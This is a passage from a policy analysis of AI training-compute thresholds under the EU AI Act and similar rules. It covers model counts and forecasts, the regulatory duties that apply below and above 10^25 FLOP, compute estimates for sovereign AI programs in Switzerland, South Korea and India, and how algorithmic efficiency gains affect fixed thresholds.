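Much of the growth in the number of models came from a few companies crossing the threshold repeatedly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. The total of twelve developers is also within the range of 5 to 15 providers for which experts wrote the European safety chapter.

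A few of the twelve look like latecomers, though. Mistral's larger model used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a twentieth of Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26. The model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company, used about half as much compute as Mistral's. DeepSeek, which Californian business groups cited as a small developer with risky models, is not on the list.

### How uncertain the counts are

Epoch calculates training compute from the size of a model and its dataset, or from the chips used and how long they ran, if the developer publishes those details. Otherwise it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method would have put Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24.

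Epoch labels ten of the 33 entries speculative, and eight of those have no numerical estimate. Its best guess for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the plausible range is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so possibly only one model was above the higher threshold. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but Epoch cannot rule out that they are above it.

These errors matter more for latecomers than for the leaders. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI each have a model at 5 × 10^25 FLOP or more, and would stay above the European threshold even if Epoch had overestimated their compute threefold. Aramco, Huawei, Inflection and Nvidia have nothing above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size would put them below the threshold, although Inflection reported its own figure.

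The list also misses about a year and a half of releases. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch's data up to August 2026 and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute. That doesn't show that other countries have stayed below the threshold. A run of 10^25 FLOP is only 2% of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, so a latecomer could cross the threshold without changing those shares much.

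### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. They start from the world's total supply of AI computing. Training compute in Epoch's data grew 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while another researcher forecast 3.4-fold annual growth for all AI computing. Kumar and Manning give the second figure three times the weight of the first, for an average of about 4.1-fold a year.

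They then assume that 40% of this compute goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years. The rest goes to experiments and to running models for users. Finally, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes based on past patterns, in which roughly 90% went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest and about 9% to the next tenfold band down. Kumar and Manning draw models at random from each band until its compute runs out, then count those above each threshold. They run the simulation 1,000 times to get a range.

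| End of year | Total above 10^25 FLOP | Total above 10^26 FLOP | New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

Each cell gives the median, with the 90% range in brackets. Going by the medians, developers would release about 48 new models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2028, but only 15 would be near the frontier. The other two-thirds or so would be trained with less than a tenth of the compute used for the largest model.

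Some of those will be cheaper models from the leaders, and some will come from latecomers. The forecast doesn't show how many of each, because it counts models and not developers. But it assumes what share of the year's training compute the largest run uses, which limits how many developers can train at that scale. A share of 50% leaves room for at most two developers, and a share of 5% for 20. Kumar and Manning centre their assumption on about 16%, or room for roughly six. They expect more companies to train at the frontier, citing xAI, Inflection and Mistral as recent arrivals, so a wider field is partly an assumption of their model.

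They also tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and the true counts all fell within its 90% ranges. But they had fitted the model to the same years, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

### What has happened since

So far the forecast for 10^25 looks about right. Epoch counted 24 models above that threshold at the end of 2024 and 33 in mid-2025, about halfway to the 45 that Kumar and Manning expected by the end of 2025. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months. The forecast implies that 32 will pass it in the whole of 2026.

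There is less evidence of growth among the largest training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is two models above 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, though their range includes zero. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than they expected, or developers have stopped publishing enough for outsiders to tell.

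Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) separately forecasts about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. In its most cautious scenario, investment levels off and only one or two developers keep building at the largest scale, but 61 models pass 10^26 by 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore catch many models even if progress at the frontier were disappointing.

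Developers outside the leading group could, in principle, get the computing power they need. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

### How long a latecomer has

A simple formula gives the time until a developer reaches a fixed threshold:

t = ln(T / C0) / ln(g)

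Here t is the time in years, T is the threshold, C0 is the compute used in the developer's largest run today, and g is the factor by which its runs grow each year. For a developer at 10^24 FLOP whose runs grow fourfold a year, the time to 10^25 is ln(10) / ln(4) = 2.303 / 1.386, or about 1.7 years. Reaching 10^26 takes twice as long, about 3.3 years.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that training compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch estimates about fivefold annual growth for frontier language models since 2020. A latecomer's training compute may well grow more slowly.

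| Yearly growth in the developer's runs | Years from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | Years from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 4-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 1.39-fold | 7.0 | 14.0 |

The last row describes a developer whose budget never grows. It assumes that the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the estimate Heim and Koessler cite. To quadruple its training compute each year instead, a developer would have to spend nearly three times as much on each year's run as on the last. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, a final training run would cost about $0.7 million at 10^24 and about $23 million by the time the developer reached 10^26. A start-up with willing investors could afford that, but most universities could not.

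A developer whose training runs grow more slowly than the largest runs has more time before it crosses a fixed threshold, but it will be further behind when it does. Suppose its biggest run is now 10^24 FLOP and doubles each year, while the world's largest, now about 5 × 10^26, grows fivefold each year. When the developer reaches 10^25, the world's largest run will be around 10^29. The developer will have gone from 500 times behind to 10,000 times behind, yet the AI Act will presume that its model is among the most advanced.

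The developer could contest that presumption. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the capability standard is not fixed, and the Commission will consider benchmark scores and how far a model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer 10,000 times behind the frontier in compute ought to succeed. But it has to assemble the evidence itself, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It also can't win an exemption by arguing that its safety precautions have removed the risk.

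Developers have some control over how much of their compute counts toward the threshold. Many use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Under the guidelines, a provider can leave out the compute used to train the larger model, but it must count the compute used to generate any training data that it keeps private, including data it later discards. So a latecomer that learns from someone else's model can build a more capable model before it reaches 10^25 than one that starts from scratch.

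### European duties below 10^25

The invented laboratory, at 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, already has duties if it offers its model in the EU. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text prompts into images or video. The laboratory used 18 times that much compute. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) puts the cost of training at 10^23 FLOP at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, well within the means of a small company. In May 2025, Epoch knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, about ten times as many as were above 10^25.

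A model with one narrow purpose, such as forecasting the weather or transcribing speech, stays outside this tier even at 10^24 FLOP. Providers of the rest must:

- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request;
- supply information to companies that build products on the model;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
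- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Providers of open-source models need only adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. The Commission interprets "open-source" strictly, so a laboratory loses the exemption if it limits its model to research, charges commercial users or requires large users to buy a separate licence. It also loses the exemption once its model counts as a systemic risk.

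These duties are mostly paperwork. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories fill in a standard form covering topics such as datasets, computing and energy use, and should keep it for at least ten years. A foreign laboratory can avoid these duties by staying out of the European market. If it clearly rules out use in the EU and another company builds the model into a European product anyway, the Commission treats the other company as the provider.

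#### Firms that adapt an existing model

The Commission generally treats a firm that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a firm modifying it would have to use more than about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to count as a new provider. The hypothetical laboratory could use its entire 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP on the modification, and that would be less than 5% of the original compute.

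The rule is stricter when the firm does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The firm must compare its own compute with a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model poses a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The second figure is under 2% of the compute in the laboratory's usual training run. A small firm that adapts a model can therefore take on duties it would have avoided if the upstream developer had disclosed the training compute.

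Even so, the rule largely meets industry's 2025 objection about modified models, since a slight change now brings no provider duties. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that firms making small modifications "should not be unduly burdened". A firm that passes the one-third mark need document only its changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified version is too, and the firm takes on the full duties. The Commission thinks few modifications reach the one-third mark today but expects more to do so as developers spend more on them.

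#### Designation by the Commission

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can still face the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can designate a smaller model if it judges the model's capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The provider of a designated model can ask for a review after six months, but must give new reasons.

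Reach is one criterion that could affect latecomers. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study of how to measure it by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. The researchers acknowledge that using reach could bring in more providers. A modest national model that became popular across Europe might qualify even though an obscure model with the same training compute would not.

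The European Commission's *Article 52*, an official copy of the Act's text as amended in July 2026, requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. Outsiders may eventually be able to use that list instead of relying on estimates.

### What it costs to cross

There seems to be no public estimate of what the systemic-risk duties cost a provider, but a hypothetical example shows how the relative cost falls as training runs grow. Suppose a provider needs ten specialists at $200,000 a year each and $1 million of outside testing. The total of $3 million is 43% of Heim and Koessler's $7 million computing bill for a run of 10^25 FLOP, but 4% of the $70 million bill for a run of 10^26 FLOP.

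Compliance costs grow relative to computing costs as computing gets cheaper. On the cited trend, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $0.7 million in 2031, and compliance would cost four times as much as the computing. Compliance would be a smaller share of the whole budget, because research staff and earlier experiments usually cost far more than the final run. Still, each year the threshold stays at 10^25, it becomes less safe to assume that any developer who can afford to cross it can also afford to comply.

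Fines can also take a larger share of a small firm's turnover. The maximum is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the limit is more than 3% for any company with turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also order a model off the market. It could not use any of these powers until 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

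A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. It may know this before training begins. In its guidelines, the Commission promised particular consideration for companies that had not offered a systemic-risk model before August 2025 and were training or planning one at that time, but it did not say how much extra time they would get.

### Mistral after the threshold

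Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, is one later entrant that has crossed the threshold. Epoch estimates that Mistral Large used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and Mistral Large 2 about twice that. Epoch inferred the first figure from the reported training cost and a French cloud company's prices, so Mistral Large may have been below the threshold. Both models came out in 2024, so Mistral has until August 2027 to bring them into compliance with the Act.

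Crossing the threshold doesn't appear to have slowed Mistral down. The company signed the EU's code of practice in July 2025, according to Europe Alternatives' directory entry *Mistral AI*. That December it released Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model that anyone could download. In August 2026 it announced plans for up to 1 gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). That is about the size of the largest AI data centre Epoch knew of in September 2026.

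Mistral's chief executive may still be right that European rules burden start-ups more than they burden large American companies. The rules did not stop Mistral from growing, but without them it might have released more models, or released them sooner.

Mistral has also faced little enforcement. Because Mistral Large 3 came out after August 2025, the Act required a public summary of its training content from the start. The European Open Source AI Index records no information on Mistral's training data. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data and quotes its policy: "We do not communicate on our training datasets." Mistral may have published a summary that neither organisation counted. If it did not, the Commission could not fine it during the model's first eight months on the market.

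## How sovereign AI programs measure up against the thresholds

Of the nine state-backed models compared below, only one, from the Saudi state oil company Aramco, seems to have reached the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and none is close to 10^26. Switzerland's Apertus reached about two-thirds of the European threshold, and the Korean and Indian models reached less than half.

Sovereign AI programs are state-backed efforts to build models or computing capacity under national control. They are a good test of the critics' forecast that latecomers will eventually reach the thresholds, because a government can pay for a training run that no local investor would fund.

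### Apertus as a worked example

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. To apply the formula C = 6 × N × D, one first has to check what the published numbers refer to. Apertus is a dense model, so all 70 billion of its parameters are active. Developers may train on far fewer tokens than they collect. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report training the model on 15 trillion. The estimate is therefore

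C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The team's own figure is 6.74 × 10^24, or 7% more. A gap of that size is unsurprising because the formula ignores some operations, such as comparing each token with earlier ones.

The hardware records provide a second check. Running on 4,096 chips, the cluster processed 723 tokens per chip each second, or about 3 million in total. At that speed, processing 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days, or 5.8 million chip-hours, which is close to the roughly 6 million the team reports.

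### Estimates for the other programs

News reports usually give a model's total parameters, which can be a poor guide to training compute. The Korean and Indian models in the table are all mixtures of experts, a design that divides much of the network into parts and uses only a few for each token. Sarvam 105B, from the Indian start-up Sarvam AI, has 106 billion parameters but uses about 10 billion per token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026). Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* reports that the model was trained on 12 trillion tokens, which works out to about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the smaller version of Apertus, a dense model with 8 billion parameters, took about the same amount.

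| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Increase needed to reach 10^25 | Increase needed to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco's model (Saudi Arabia) | – | – | About 10^25 | About at the threshold | 10-fold |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.7 × 10^24 | 1.5-fold | 15-fold |
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.6-fold | 26-fold |
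| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG, South Korea) | 37 billion | 10–20 trillion (assumed) | 2.2–4.4 × 10^24 | 2.3- to 4.5-fold | 23- to 45-fold |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom, South Korea) | 33 billion | 8.5 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 6-fold | 59-fold |
| Motif 3 beta (Motif, South Korea) | 13 billion | 10–20 trillion (assumed) | 0.8–1.6 × 10^24 | 6- to 13-fold | 64- to 128-fold |
| Solar Open 2 (Upstage, South Korea) | 15 billion | 10 trillion | 9.0 × 10^23 | 11-fold | 111-fold |
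| Sarvam 105B (India) | About 10 billion | 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14-fold | 139-fold |
| Param2 (BharatGen, India) | 2.4 billion | 10–20 trillion (assumed) | 1.4–2.9 × 10^23 | 35- to 69-fold | 350- to 690-fold |

The Aramco figure comes from Epoch, and the true figure may be below the threshold. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023. The inputs for SK Telecom come from the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), and those for Upstage come from the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026). The active parameter counts for LG and Motif come from a comparison of the Korean models, *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026). The count for BharatGen comes from *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model.

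The estimates for LG, Motif and BharatGen are based on an assumed 10 to 20 trillion training tokens, about the range for most of the other models. That assumption would have to be far too low to change the result, because to reach 10^25 FLOP, LG would have needed 45 trillion tokens, Motif 128 trillion and BharatGen nearly 700 trillion.

Some of the models also build on earlier ones, whose training compute could be counted too. Upstage started Solar Open 2 with part of its predecessor, Solar Open. Even if all of Solar Open's planned compute, about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, were included, the total would be 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a fifth of the European threshold. LG "upcycled" an earlier model, using its trained parameters as the starting point for a larger one, according to 정 (2026), in *'독파모' 4강 승부처는 '효율'…모델별 전략 뜯어보니*.

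Generating synthetic data would probably add less compute. SK Telecom used its own and other models to generate some of its training text. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. Generating a trillion tokens with a model the size of A.X K2 would add 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 4% of A.X K2's total.

#### Fine-tunes of foreign models

The table leaves out national models adapted from foreign ones, such as Sarvam's earlier model, Sarvam M, which is built on the French model Mistral Small. Artificial Analysis lists Sarvam M at 23.6 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 100 billion tokens would use about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.14% of the European threshold. The original developer used most of the compute behind such a model, and as the previous section explained, the European Commission would not normally treat the firm that adapted it as a new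 provider.

Building on a model that another developer has released lets a latecomer offer a national model cheaply without coming near a threshold. But it depends on other developers continuing to release good models, which is one reason governments pay to train their own from scratch.

#### Duties that already apply

All nine models are probably above 10^23 FLOP, so the EU's lighter duties apply if their developers offer them there, though developers have longer to comply for models released before August 2025. All four Korean teams have posted their parameters on Hugging Face, where Europeans can download them. LG and SK Telecom use the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, so they should qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions. Motif requires written permission for anything other than personal, educational and non-commercial research use, so on the Commission's strict reading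 of "open-source" it would also have to keep full technical documentation.

### What limits the training runs

#### South Korea: chips and deadlines

South Korea's science ministry runs its national AI project as a contest. It chose five teams in 2025, dropped two in January 2026, added Motif, and then cut it in August. The winners of each round get government-supplied chips for the next. As a result, the teams do short training runs on modest clusters, and two of them have explained how these limits determined the size of their models.

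SK Telecom designed A.X K2 to fit the compute it expected from about 70 days on 512 Nvidia B200 chips. It had 16.2 trillion tokens available but used only about half, because the compute and the schedule did not allow more. Training on all of them would have used about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Upstage planned its first model in much the same way. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) starts with 480 B200s, three months and a target of 20 trillion tokens, and concludes that about 10 billion active parameters would be feasible.

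SK Telecom and Upstage each used less compute to train their latest model than the one before it. SK Telecom used about 10 trillion tokens for A.X K1 and 8.5 trillion for A.X K2, with the same number of active parameters, so its compute fell by about 15%. Upstage's fell by about a quarter between Solar Open and Solar Open 2. Both newer models have more parameters in total, and SK Telecom reports gains of more than 30 percentage points on some benchmarks. The two companies made better models with less compute, contrary to the growth argument's assumption that latecomers' training runs would grow at roughly the pace of the frontier. This is a short record, though, with only two models from each company, made for contest rounds a few months apart.

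LG, by contrast, is building larger models. K-EXAONE 2.0 has 37 billion active parameters, up from 23 billion in its predecessor, according to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE 2.0 750B A37B*. Lim Woo-hyung, who co-leads the company's AI research, called a much larger model an unavoidable strategic choice and said that small models alone would not close the gap with the big technology companies (안 and 서, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"*).

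A team could build a strong model and still lose state support. The ministry described Motif 3 as the highest-performing model from outside the United States and China but dropped the company because the judges gave it lower marks for usability. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* that the remaining three teams will get about 1,000 B200s in the second half of 2026, up from about 768 in the first.

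#### Switzerland: a shared machine and strict data rules

The Apertus team trained on Alps, a public research supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, using a grant of computing time. The team used up to 4,096 chips for several months, the largest job Alps had ever run. Other scientists also need Alps, so the team could not simply have kept training until it passed 10^25 FLOP.

Running more chips at once would have brought diminishing returns. In the team's tests, efficiency fell to 80% at 4,096 chips when the work per training step was held constant. The engineers also had to deal with slow storage, a fault in Nvidia's driver software and an operating system bug that crashed parts of the machine. The report lists a core team of 17.

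The team also chose to use only openly available text and to remove pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling by January 2025, including pages collected before the opt-out. That still left 15 trillion tokens, more than SK Telecom used, so data was probably a weaker limit than computing time.

#### India: spread-out funding and cheap models

India's national AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission, has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (roughly $1.1 billion), according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam releases 30B and 105B LLMs under Apache 2.0* (2026). The mission chose 12 organisations to build models, including Sarvam. India's Press Information Bureau puts the financial and computing support for Sarvam at 246.72 crore rupees (roughly $26 million).

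Even that amount could, in theory, pay for a run above 10^25 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of $1.80 an hour, it would rent about 14 million hours on H100s, which are the same generation as the Swiss chips. The Swiss team got 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP from about 6 million hours, and at that rate 14 million hours would yield about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B together used only about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Sarvam also had to pay for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and it may not have spent all the support.

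Sarvam builds small models partly for commercial reasons. Models with few active parameters are cheap to train and run, and the company designed Sarvam 30B to work on hardware as modest as a laptop. This suits India, where many customers cannot pay American prices.

### When the programs could cross

Several programs already have, or will soon have, enough hardware to reach 10^25 FLOP within months. Reaching 10^26 would take most of them years.

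| Hardware | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A third of the 1,000 B200s planned for Korea's teams | 21 months | 17 years |
| All 1,000 B200s | 7 months | 6 years |
| 4,096 H100s or GH200s, as used by Sarvam and Apertus | 4 months | 4 years |
| All 10,752 chips in Alps | 7 weeks | 17 months |
| The 8-exaflop supercomputer planned for India | 5 weeks | 12 months |

The Korean rows use the speed implied by SK Telecom's plan, about 5.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip. The 4,096-chip row uses the Swiss team's estimate that it could realistically repeat its run in about 90 days, including failures and restarts. The Alps row optimistically assumes that a larger cluster would be just as efficient. The last row assumes that the supercomputer delivers 40% of its rated speed and that the rating is for the kind of arithmetic used in training. Every row also assumes that one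 developer gets all the hardware for one run.

How Korea's program compares with the thresholds depends largely on whether the 1,000 chips are for each team or for all three together, which Lee leaves unclear. SK Telecom and Upstage each based their plans on about 500 chips, which suggests the figure is per team, unless the companies supplied some of their own.

LG seems the Korean team most likely to cross the EU threshold first. It aims to finish its next model by January 2027, according to *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상* (황, 2026). With 1,000 B200s for five months, it could use about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. If LG builds the model on K-EXAONE 2.0, the earlier compute would probably count under the EU's cumulative measure, bringing the total to between 9 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A program can therefore reach the threshold by repeatedly extending one model, even if each round of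 training uses less compute than the threshold.

Sarvam is the other likely candidate. Its co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in July 2026 that a model with more than a trillion parameters would arrive within six months, Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*. The model was still at the planning stage on 17 November, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

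The compute needed to train the new model will depend heavily on how many of its parameters it uses for each token. If it uses about a tenth, as Sarvam 105B does, training on 12 trillion tokens would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 17 trillion tokens. If it uses a twentieth, as A.X K2 does, training on 12 trillion tokens would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Sarvam has enough chips to train either version. NVIDIA says the company trained its earlier models on at least 4,096 H100s.

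Sarvam can probably afford a final training run at 10^25 FLOP, but might not be able to afford one at 10^26. At the Swiss team's efficiency and Heim and Koessler's rental price, the run would cost about $16 million at 10^25 and $160 million at 10^26. Both figures are more than twice Heim and Koessler's estimates because the Swiss team got less computation out of each chip-hour. Sarvam AI's *Announcing Series B* (2026) says the company had raised $234 million by June, so Sarvam would spend about two-thirds of that on a 10^26 run before paying staff or running experiments.

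Governments could raise these limits quickly. South Korea's science ministry is considering a separate programme for frontier-level models. Even with such a programme, a developer would need nearly 6,000 B200s, all training one model, to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year at SK Telecom's per-chip speed.

### How much sovereignty the programs attain

*Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment essay, uses India and the United Arab Emirates to examine how much independence a middle power can realistically achieve. Joshi describes sovereign AI as a country's ability to design, develop and govern AI with its own infrastructure, data and talent. A country may have this ability only in part, for example if it controls its models and data centres but imports its chips. Joshi concludes that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries and recommends "managed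 interdependence", in which a country accepts some foreign dependence without relying wholly on the United States or China.

Joshi's main example is a supercomputer planned in India. G42, a technology group owned by the Emirati state, agreed in February 2026 to set it up with an Abu Dhabi university and the American chip company Cerebras. Emirati investors will pay for it, but Indian law will govern its use and require the data to stay in India. A domestic developer could use the machine to pass 10^25 FLOP in weeks, though India will have to rely on a foreign owner and American chips.

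The models in the table show the same mixture. Sarvam trained entirely in India, but on Nvidia chips and with Nvidia's technical help. SK Telecom built A.X K2 to reduce South Korea's reliance on foreign systems, but the model's largest source of English web text was a dataset that Nvidia published. The first stage of training used 3.7 trillion tokens of English web text and 1.1 trillion of Korean. Upstage is working with FuriosaAI, a Korean chip designer, but it too planned its first model around Nvidia chips.

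Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, compares India today to colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he told a conference in Bengaluru in November. On the same day, Sarvam opened a service for developers that runs foreign models as well as its own on chips in India. The service is close to what Joshi recommends. Indian customers can keep their data in the country while using models that Indian companies cannot yet match.

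### Whether a threshold has changed anyone's plans

There is no evidence that any of these programs has changed its plans because of a compute threshold. Apertus's computing grant is enough to explain why its training run stopped at two-thirds of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although a developer trying to avoid the duties above that threshold might well stop there too. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also list larger models first among their future directions.

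The Apertus team chose its training data partly to comply with the AI Act's data rules, which apply to general-purpose models far below 10^25 FLOP. The Act's lower tier therefore affected this latecomer more than the frontier threshold did.

In South Korea, SK Telecom and Upstage say that chips and time limited the size of their models. LG and Sarvam want to build bigger models, and the Korean government is supplying more chips even though the country has its own 10^26 threshold. A developer might not disclose a decision to stay below a threshold, so the lack of evidence for such decisions doesn't prove that nobody has made one. But most of these programs fail the counterfactual test from the first section, because they ran out of chips or time before a threshold could affect them.

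The next models from LG and Sarvam may be a better test of whether the thresholds constrain late developers. If either model passes 10^25 FLOP, its developer will have to take on the EU's systemic-risk duties, contest the classification or keep the model out of Europe. Keeping it out would be awkward for LG, whose current licence lets anyone in the world download, change and sell its model.

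## Whether better algorithms push thresholds down

As algorithms improve, models of the same ability take less compute to train, so a regulator that wants to keep covering them has a reason to lower its threshold. At a commonly estimated rate of improvement, a 10^26 FLOP threshold lowered this way would take less than two years to reach a developer that now trains at 10^24 FLOP. A regulator that wants to cover only the leaders has to raise its threshold instead. SK Telecom and Upstage are small examples of algorithmic progress, since each built a better model with less compute than its previous one.

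### Effective compute

Researchers describe this kind of progress with a quantity called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is relative to a starting point. Suppose a developer needed 10^25 FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2024, and new methods reach it with 10^24 two years later. Efficiency has risen tenfold, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with the new methods has an effective compute of 10^26 in 2024 terms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay by Anson Ho, counts better training data as an efficiency gain, along with better model designs and training methods.

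A legislature could write its threshold in effective compute, and the number of actual operations needed to cross it would fall automatically as algorithms improved. Heim and Koessler advise against this because researchers don't agree on which test to measure performance with, a developer can't know its model's score before training, and an outsider who checked the figure might learn trade secrets.

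### How fast efficiency improves

The best-known estimate is from Ho and colleagues (2024), who analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, nearly a threefold improvement each year. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) put the improvement over the whole period at about 22,000-fold in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

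The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, and several later ones are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Ho co-wrote, estimates about sixfold a year, though its main method relies heavily on 12 of Meta's Llama models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, which also published Barnett's paper, examines how quickly followers cut the compute needed to match an earlier model. It fits a line through the models that reached a given score on a ten-benchmark index with record-low compute, and repeats this for a series of scores. The median decline was 16-fold a year, but individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, so one or two unusual models can determine a result. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

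For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's seven-and-a-half-month-older Qwen2.5-72B using about a tenth of the training compute. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* points out that the newer model also costs more to use, because it writes many more tokens for each answer. Some of the apparent efficiency gain therefore comes from moving computation from training to use.

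In the Epoch AI essay, Ho guesses that efficiency now improves about tenfold a year, including gains from the later stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At tenfold a year, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than OpenAI's GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for much of the progress.

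Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this directly by training small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold over the period and newer methods 3.7-fold. Together they improved efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, far below the other estimates. Data's larger contribution is fairly good news for latecomers, who can download the same datasets, although Patel and Han think careful data filtering may matter less for large models.

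### Whether small developers get the gains

Some algorithmic improvements save a larger share of the compute in a large training run than in a small one. In an invented example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new method is twice as efficient as the old one at 10^15 FLOP and 1,000 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

Gundlach and colleagues found that most past progress was of this kind. They first took a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. Most of the modern components had improved efficiency less than twofold. They then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

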